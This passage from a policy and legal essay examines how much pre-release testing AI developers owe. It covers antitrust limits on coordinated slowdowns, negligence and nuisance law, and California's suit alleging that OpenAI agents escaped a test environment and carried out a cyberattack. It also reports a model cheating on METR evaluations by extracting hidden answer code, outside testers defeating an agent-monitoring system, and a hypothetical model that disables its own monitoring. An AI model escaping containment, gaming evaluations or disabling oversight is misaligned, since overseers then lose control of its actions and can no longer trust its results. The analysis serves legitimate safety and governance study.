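2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. A model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate, for example, might have to pass agreed safety checks before further development. The limits could also cover computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.
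3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, would coordinate internationally and verify compliance.

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Endorsing common limits in principle is much easier than accepting a specific limit. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, so even full agreement among the others would not have included Meta. Trump also opposed the idea and called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

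### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

An agreement among competitors to be careful must comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without asking about their benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

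Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to succeed. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Companies face less legal risk if they fund safety research together and each decides its own development schedule, but that wouldn't give the careful developer the assurance it wants about its rival's release date.

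European law also has a precedent, which Loupia (2026) raised in connection with the AI proposals in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing not to compete on technology that would clean diesel emissions better than the law required. An AI agreement that capped testing at ten days would resemble that cartel. A thirty-day minimum would have the opposite aim, though it would also delay products that customers want.

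According to the newsletter aicentral in *The "Safety" Cartel*, companies have had little official guidance since December 2024, when US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The newsletter reported that public consultation on a replacement had closed without producing one.

By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports their claims that the coordination began in July and would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but they object to rivals arranging it privately, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual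 accountability".

Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) opposes an exemption, and a summary of the article calls the companies' request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among leading developers could protect their profits and keep out new competitors as well as dangerous models. A legislature could avoid much of the problem by setting the same minimum tests for all companies, including those that took no part in the talks.

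Antitrust law doesn't stop a developer from being careful on its own. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. Each company can publish its own tests, delay its own model and announce what it would do under a common rule.

### China

An agreement among American developers to slow down would do little to reassure them about Chinese developers. If a Chinese company could overtake them during the slowdown, they would still have to decide whether to hold back when a rival might not.

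Whether developers owe restraint when their rivals show none depends on the size of their lead. If American developers were six months ahead of China, they could all spend an extra month on testing and still be five months ahead. Competition with China wouldn't justify skipping that month, although it could justify refusing a year's delay. Anthropic already applies this reasoning in its policy to its own lead over competitors.

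A longer slowdown would need China's participation, which Amodei's essay may have made harder to secure. He wanted American developers to keep or widen their lead while asking China to cooperate later. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It is hard to build trust with a country while telling it that the agreement is meant to keep it behind. That could increase the enmity that makes a race dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

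The two governments would also need a way to check what happens in each other's data centres without exposing commercial or military secrets. Until they have one, each may suspect the other of secretly training a more powerful model.

### What a developer owes when its rivals rush

The claim that restraint by a single developer protects nobody is sometimes true. If a rival has published the weights of a model that can carry out a certain cyberattack, attackers already have that ability, so a developer that withholds it from its own model may protect few people.

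The view that restraint is owed only when rivals restrain too is false for faults specific to the developer's own model. If that model sometimes disables its monitoring software, further testing could protect every hospital that uses the model, however careless the rival is. Before cutting a test because of competition, a developer would therefore have to determine which harms the rival's release had made unavoidable, and three days of testing may be too few to do so.

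The payoff tables also leave out the public. Even if we can use them to predict that two companies will rush, they don't show that the companies are entitled to. A patient whose records hackers steal isn't a competitor and hasn't refused to cooperate with anyone, so by Lister's distinction a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce what a developer owes her. Competition can still affect how large a sacrifice is reasonable. Requiring a company to accept a smaller market share to avoid a serious risk would be much easier to justify than requiring it to go bankrupt for a tiny reduction in risk.

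Some precautions put a developer at little disadvantage even when rivals don't match them. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "unilaterally and at reasonable costs". If the payoff in the assurance game for being careful against a rushing rival were 1 instead of 0, the expected payoff would be 1 + 2*p* for care and 1 + *p* for rushing, where *p* is the probability that the rival is careful. A developer would then do better by being careful if there were any chance that its rival would be too. Developers can often keep the disadvantage small by starting tests during training or delaying only a model's most dangerous functions.

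Developers also sometimes make larger sacrifices alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed training in November 2026. These decisions show that some pauses are possible despite competition, though they don't prove that a company could hold back for years.

Even under the conditional view, the three-day developer should say publicly what common rule it would accept, support that rule before legislators and publish enough about its tests for others to rely on. An offer to show restraint if rivals do means little from a company that hides its own conduct or never asks its rivals to join it. The developer should also have evidence that its rival is about to release a poorly tested model, because otherwise two companies could each cut their tests over a rumour about the other.

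### Whether one developer can influence others

The conditional view assumes that a careful developer's choices don't affect what its rivals do. If the developer's restraint leads rivals to show restraint too, it protects people beyond the developer's own customers, and the developer falls less far behind.

Anthropic claims to have had this kind of influence, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, and there are other explanations. METR had introduced the idea behind such policies, and governments were asking all these companies for safety commitments. Publishing a framework is also much cheaper than delaying a profitable model, so a company might copy the framework and still release its own model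 first.

Better evidence would come from what rivals do when one company delays. Suppose a developer announces four more weeks of testing for a stated danger, and two rivals then add tests for the same danger and postpone their releases. That would suggest the developer influenced them, especially if they had planned to release on time. Their internal messages could show whether they were following its example or had independently found the same fault. If the rivals instead released earlier to win the developer's customers, the delay would have made the race worse.

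The change in Anthropic's policy offers another test. If its promise to pause had encouraged other companies to keep similar promises, some of them should have weakened theirs after February 2026 and cited Anthropic's decision or the competition it described. If they kept their promises, they probably had other reasons for making them. An event that affects the whole industry, such as the Hugging Face attack, makes such comparisons harder, because several companies may become more careful at once without influencing each other.

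## The view that general law already requires reasonable care in these choices

A developer that shortened its tests because its rivals had done so could raise that in an American court, but judges treat what competitors do only as evidence of what is reasonable. Some lawyers therefore think no new norm is needed to find fault with a three-day test. Companies that make cars, medicines and ladders already have to take reasonable care not to injure people, and these lawyers see no reason to treat AI developers differently.

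On this view, a choice that no AI statute settles can still be negligent, an unfair business practice or a public nuisance. The gaps in California's SB 53 are then smaller than they look, because older, more general law covers much of the same ground. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, took this position when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as writing that AI companies, "like any business", are responsible for developing their models safely.

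### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Negligence is the most general of these laws. In the United States, a person who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

1. The defendant had a duty to take care not to injure people in the plaintiff's position.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken. Lawyers call the required conduct the *standard of care*.
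3. The breach caused the injury, and the injury was a foreseeable enough result of it.
4. The plaintiff suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

Suppose a developer tests a model for three days and misses a fault, and hackers then use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because the surgeons can't see her scans. To win a negligence claim, her family would have to establish duty, breach, causation and harm. The length of the test bears mainly on breach and causation.

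Duty is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish in California, where the Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Courts can make exceptions, based partly on how foreseeable the injury was. OpenAI is contesting duty in Florida, where survivors and victims' families are suing over the accused gunman's use of ChatGPT before a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

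OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). A company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. So if ChatGPT is a product, a plaintiff might win by showing that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI tested it too little. In late November OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the amended suits, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

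The kind of harm can also decide a case. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak hadn't injured the owners or damaged their property. A shop that loses a week's sales because hackers shut down its payment provider could be denied recovery for the same reason, however careless the AI developer was.

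### Why obeying a statute isn't enough

A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent. Courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum, so complying with it is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. A developer that published everything SB 53 requires could therefore still lose a negligence case over the tests it described.

Breaking a statute has a stronger effect, because under the doctrine of *negligence per se* a court may presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. The law needn't be about AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight suits discussed in a motion against OpenAI rely on this doctrine, and all four cite California's criminal ban on aiding or encouraging suicide.

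Courts sometimes accept a statutory minimum as enough. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child became severely ill after taking aspirin, and his mother couldn't read the English warning on the packet. California's Supreme Court declined to require a Spanish warning because lawmakers and regulators had considered the language of drug labels and required only English. A court might similarly accept a minimum length of testing that Congress had debated and chosen, unless the developer's own tests had revealed an unexplained fault. Developers could draw little support for this argument from SB 53, because California's legislators never chose a length.

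### What other companies do

The leading American case on industry custom concerns radio receivers on tugs. In March 1928, two tugs, one called the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Several other tugs had heard forecasters' radio warnings of the storm and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied receivers.

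A federal appeals court ruled against the tugs' owner in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence often matches common practice but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio receiver was cheap and could have saved the barges. Strictly, the court was deciding whether the tugs were seaworthy, but lawyers apply the same reasoning to negligence.

Industry custom can help either side in a case about AI. If every other developer tested coding models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, a company that skipped those tests would have trouble explaining why. If nobody ran such tests, the company would have a better defence, though it could still lose if the tests were cheap and the danger was obvious. A court might give custom less weight in an industry with so few leading companies, because the developer citing a common practice may have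 helped to establish it.

### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later, Hand proposed a way to decide how much care is reasonable. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

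*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a precaution makes harm less likely but still possible, *P* should be the reduction in probability. In an invented example, two more weeks of testing would cost a developer $30 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Since that $50 million reduction exceeds the $30 million cost, a developer that skipped the tests would be negligent under this formula.

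The result changes easily. The table varies only the probabilities, keeping the cost at $30 million and the harm at $10 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Chance of harm without the extra tests | Chance with them | Expected harm avoided | Negligent to skip them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | $200 million | Yes |
| 1% | 0.5% | $50 million | Yes |
| 1% | 0.8% | $20 million | No |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $5 million | No |

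The tests are worth $30 million only if they lower the chance of harm by at least 0.3 percentage points. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether the tests would do that.

The cost is uncertain too. If $12 million of the $30 million is profit on sales that a rival makes instead, the developer loses that money but the economy as a whole may not. But a delay may also harm patients who would have benefited from the model, and that loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

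### When nobody knows the probability

A brake manufacturer can use years of crash records to estimate how often its brakes fail, but a developer about to release a new model has no such record. The best evidence about the model's faults would come from the tests the developer is deciding whether to run, so the developer has to guess what they would find before it can calculate whether they are worthwhile.

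A court could not use executives' public estimates of AI risk to calculate how much two more weeks of testing would have reduced the danger from one model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, but that is a guess about the whole technology over many years.

Very large harms make the difficulty worse. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, reducing the risk by only three in a million would justify spending $30 million. No existing test could show whether two weeks of work had achieved a reduction that small, so the choice between more testing and release would depend on whether the person deciding believed it had.

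Hand himself conceded in a later case, in 1949, that probability could in theory be estimated from statistics but that the statistics were never available. California judges don't normally give jurors his formula. Instead, they tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. A written warning from the developer's staff, or a test that an executive cancelled to meet a launch date, would probably influence jurors more than an economist's estimate.

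The formula still settles some cases. If a $200,000 test had somewhere between a 5% and a 20% chance of revealing a fault that could cost $50 million, the developer should have run it, even if nobody could estimate the chance more precisely. The formula also helps locate disagreements. If two experts agree on the cost of the tests and the possible loss, they can see that they disagree about how much the tests would have found.

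### Unfair competition and public nuisance

Two other parts of California's general law can apply to a choice before it has injured anyone in particular. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be unfair even if no other statute bans it. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), California's Supreme Court explained that a legislature doesn't permit something merely by failing to forbid it. But courts can't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid conduct that a statute expressly permits.

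By that reasoning, a law stating that developers may release a model after three days would protect the three-day developer, but SB 53's silence on the matter does not provide that protection. The meaning of "unfair" is harder to settle. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy lawmakers have already adopted. Under the second approach, a plaintiff might cite the finding in SB 53 that public safety depends partly on developers taking due care.

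A *public nuisance* is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a typical example. Courts decide what is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the activity, which resembles Hand's comparison. California's Civil Code protects anything done under the "express authority" of a statute, but a gap in a statute isn't express authority.

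Nuisance law began with smoke, noise and blocked roads, and judges disagree about how far to extend it. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. A court could follow either precedent in a case about software that attacks other companies' computers.

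### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now applying both laws to OpenAI's testing, in a suit Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. The suit is mainly about how safely OpenAI ran its tests, not how long they lasted.

In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits some safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. It also alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and for several weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state says the company kept testing more powerful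 models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them.

OpenAI could defend the alleged removal of safeguards, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may need a version that doesn't refuse to try. But a model with fewer safeguards needs stronger containment and closer monitoring, so the allegations about containment and monitoring are more serious. More testing is also not always more careful, since thirty days of tests in a poorly contained environment could do more damage than three.

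On nuisance, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the testing's value to society, as International Business Times UK reports. It says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that covers many kinds of incident, not just cyberattacks. The state wants OpenAI to return money it gained through the alleged misconduct. It also wants a court order requiring the company to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

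The order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the civil penalties. If a court found 80 violations and fined each of the two OpenAI defendants $2,500 per violation, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as one for each person a false assurance misled.

OpenAI answered that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did. It told the Associated Press that this included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify agents that depart from instructions. These steps could help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary now, but they don't show that its precautions were reasonable in July. OpenAI also complained of being singled out, but *T.J. Hooper* suggests that similar failures at other laboratories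 wouldn't excuse its own.

Much will depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those general warnings are weak evidence that OpenAI could have predicted this escape. Earlier escapes from the same environment would be much stronger evidence, if the state can prove them. Using a company's warnings against it may also lead lawyers to advise other developers to say less in public about the dangers they see.

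### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a suit asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California is asking for much less. It is suing one developer over past incidents and wants it to test more safely.

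The nonprofits argue that nobody can currently build these systems with enough care. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed on their behalf, they allege that the companies don't fully understand their models and have no reliable way to control them. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own executives, including Amodei's 25% estimate and Elon Musk's remark that AI could destroy civilization. They also cite incidents involving government systems, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police.

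The nonprofits are suing under the Unfair Competition Law alone and use public nuisance as a reason for calling the companies' conduct unlawful or unfair, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, provided that an organisation spent the resources to protect an existing mission and not merely to prepare a lawsuit.

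Even if the nonprofits overcome that obstacle, the remedy will be hard to obtain. A court can order a company to fix a test environment and later check whether it has. But to halt all new models, a judge would have to weigh the danger against every benefit those models might bring, and decide when the developers could start again. The argument for leaving such decisions to elected legislators is strongest here. The nonprofits can reply that legislators haven't made the decision and that a court shouldn't wait for a catastrophe.

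Several states have asked for something in between. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The Hindustan Times reported that the motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued. Another eight states sued on 14 October to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints accuse the company of releasing one model after another without enough safety testing, and that Iowa's includes a separate count on testing autonomous agents.

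### Raine v. OpenAI and the week of testing

The cases closest to the three-day test concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a Google event and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

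Other plaintiffs have repeated the allegation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims that Sam Altman personally overruled his safety team because of competition. Florida's complaint also alleges that he cut the tests short, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Employees had described a rushed week of testing to the Washington Post in July 2024. OpenAI told the paper it hadn't cut corners. A member of the team that assessed the model's risks said the schedule was squeezed but a week had been enough to complete the tests.

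That disagreement is about breach. Finishing every planned test in a week would be a good defence if the plan covered the serious dangers, but a weak one if OpenAI had shortened the plan to fit the week. The plaintiffs would need the original schedule, the tests OpenAI dropped and the messages in which staff asked for more time.

OpenAI's published defence in *Raine* focuses on causation. The company says that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It says he tried to get around its safeguards. OpenAI has also acknowledged that those safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That may help the Raines, because testers can look for such a fault by holding long conversations with the model. They would still have to show that, with more time,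 OpenAI would have run that test, found the fault and fixed it before Adam used the model.

In early 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the case with about a dozen similar suits and stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There is no reported trial date or ruling on whether OpenAI was negligent.

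In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a related suit to continue over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. OpenAI wanted the suit to wait for a state case about her death, but Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His order covered which court should hear the dispute and when, and didn't address how carefully OpenAI should have tested ChatGPT.

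### Why a court may never say how many days are enough

Negligence law mostly operates after someone has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer more careful beforehand, but only to the extent that the developer expects to pay. Suppose the company in the Hand example is worth $2 billion and has no insurance. It can't lose more than $2 billion even if it causes a $10 billion disaster. The extra tests would then reduce its expected losses by only $10 million, so it would save money by skipping them, since they cost $30 million. Insurance may not solve this. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic warning investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

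A plaintiff who proves carelessness can still lose on causation. In the same example, the extra tests would have cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, preventing half of all such disasters. A plaintiff normally has to show that the missing precaution would *more likely than not* have prevented the injury, and exactly half isn't enough. If these probabilities were the only evidence, the developer would win despite being negligent by Hand's formula. The plaintiff would do better with evidence about the particular fault, such as proof that the developer cancelled a test designed to find it.

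Many disputes also end without a ruling. A developer may settle to avoid showing its internal messages to a jury, and a private settlement sets no precedent for other companies. A settlement with a state may include public promises about testing that a court can enforce, but it binds only the company that signs it.

If *Raine* reaches a jury, a verdict for the parents would probably not specify how long OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o. Jurors might find the company careless without deciding whether two weeks would have been enough, and a later jury could reach a different conclusion about another model. To argue the point, both sides would call specialists to explain what competent testing of such a model involves and how long it takes. Developers that want to avoid a lawsuit need the same information before they release a model.

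## How much testing before release is enough

How many days of testing a model needs depends on which failures matter and how rare they must be. For some failures, a specialist could use this information to calculate how many tests to run. For others, that calculation doesn't work, and a norm has to specify something else, such as who tests the model and which version they get.

### What a clean result shows

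Suppose a developer tests how often its model gives dangerous medical advice and finds no failures in *n* conversations. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

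After 30,000 clean conversations, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The true rate might be zero, but a model that fails once in 20,000 conversations would also pass this test about a fifth of the time. The table assumes the true rate is as high as each clean result allows.

| Clean test conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
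|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To get the last figure down to one failure, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, three times the number of real conversations it is worried about. If one test fails, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 test conversations to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

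None of this arithmetic requires thirty days. With enough computing power, a developer could run 30,000 short conversations in an afternoon, but someone has to check them. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. The developer could have another model check them, but if that model missed half the failures, the developer would need twice as many clean conversations to reach the same bound.

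The conversations also have to differ. Running 300 questions 100 times each gives a developer 30,000 results but covers only 300 situations. If the model's failures depend mostly on the question, the bound on the failure rate for a new question is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

### Attackers and untested situations

The rule of three assumes that real conversations resemble the test conversations, but attackers deliberately write prompts unlike those in the tests. Suppose each prompt written to get around the model's safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Ordinary users will almost never write a working prompt by accident, but an attacker whose software tries 10,000 variations has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse that prompt or post it online.

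Red-teamers therefore often care more about how much skilled effort an attack takes than about how often random prompts succeed. If experts find no way past the safeguards in 500 hours, that is good evidence that the safeguards can stop a casual attacker, but weaker evidence that they can stop a criminal group able to spend 5,000 hours.

A model can also fail without an attacker, in a situation nobody tested. For example, a developer may test one agent at a time, while a customer runs fifty together. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing each agent alone can't always predict how a group will behave, because group size can change the outcome.

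Sometimes more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

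METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. Another month of the same tests might have made each estimate more precise without settling how to treat the cheating. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Fixing a fault can make later test results misleading too. If a developer trains a model on the questions it failed, the model should do better on those questions whether or not the training removed the cause of the failures. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that developers need evidence that an improvement holds beyond the tests that revealed the problem. In practice this means writing new tests, which takes longer than rerunning old ones.

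Testing is better at revealing danger than at establishing safety, because one verified failure proves that a fault exists, but a model that passes thousands of tests may still have faults they missed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone can't establish that a model is safe in real-world conditions, and that developers and governments also need tools such as incident reporting and monitoring after release.

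### The EU's twenty business days

The most detailed public standard for testing time is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but they have a strong incentive to sign the Code because, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following it is complying with the Act.

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories promise to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The chapter gives the example that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Three days would fall far short of that. But because the number is only an example, the developer that tested for three days could argue that its method was unusually quick or that it already knew the model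 unusually well.

The Code sets no minimum for the resources evaluators receive. Signatories must provide "adequate compute budgets", along with adequate staffing and engineering support, so that evaluators can repeat tests and fix software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. The Code is more specific about expertise, which evaluators can show with, for example, a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method they designed, or three years' work in the field.

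Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal data, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would find. For the same reason, they must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to draw out dangerous abilities.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with the same adequate time and access. A developer can skip this only if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The second exception requires that the model score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and that the developer know of no other difference that would materially raise it.

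For newer models, the Code makes it difficult to use the second exception for a long series of upgrades, each only slightly more capable than the last. The earlier model in each comparison must itself have gone through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. A developer therefore can't keep comparing one exempt model with another.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that some outside evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than 20 business days. Apollo, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The requirements for counting as an independent evaluator are also still unsettled. In June 2026, the EU's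 AI Office was asking experts what they should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### Other ways to write the norm

A minimum period is only one form a testing norm could take. The table gives an example rule for each of five forms and shows how a developer could satisfy it while testing badly.

| Form | Illustrative rule | How to comply while testing badly |
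|---|---|---|
| Minimum period | Test for at least 20 business days | Start counting with an unfinished version, then change the model |
| Share of spending | Spend 5% of the training budget on safety tests | Relabel ordinary quality checks as safety tests |
| Access and staffing | Give ten qualified testers a version without safeguards | Grant access two days before release, or limit the number of queries |
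| Risk threshold | Release only if the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests | Train the model on questions like those in the test |
| Written safety case | Explain in writing why the model is safe enough | Leave out the tests that went badly |

A minimum period is the easiest to check, since an outsider needs only two dates and proof that the model stayed the same between them. There is also some evidence that weeks of work by outsiders can reveal what a company has missed. METR's *Updates* describe how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An earlier three-week exercise at Anthropic also found several. Neither exercise shows how much the testers would have found in three days, and both examined monitoring systems rather than a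 new model.

A rule that sets the testing budget as a share of training costs adjusts automatically as models become more expensive, but the cost of training a model is a poor guide to the cost of testing it. If a developer halved its training costs, the rule would let it halve its spending on safety tests for an equally dangerous model. Spending rules may be more useful for deciding who pays for testing. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in a common fund, which would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

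Testers who have access only to a restricted version of a model can't make up for it by working longer. METR reported that for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's access included the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, had less access when it tested GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage explaining that reliably judging GPT-4's dangerous abilities would require experiments on the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators themselves. Fine-tuning is extra training, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

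A developer can also withdraw access partway through a review, perhaps because a tester has found something embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights in writing before a review begins, which would make it harder for the developer to restrict them later or block follow-up tests. The paper concedes that nobody can predict every form of access an evaluator will need.

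A risk threshold seems the most precise form, but a developer can get a faulty model past it by trying repeatedly. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of completing a 30,000-conversation test without a failure. If the developer trains ten slightly different, equally faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A report on that version alone would look reassuring, so an outsider would need to know about the other nine. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge the limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it.

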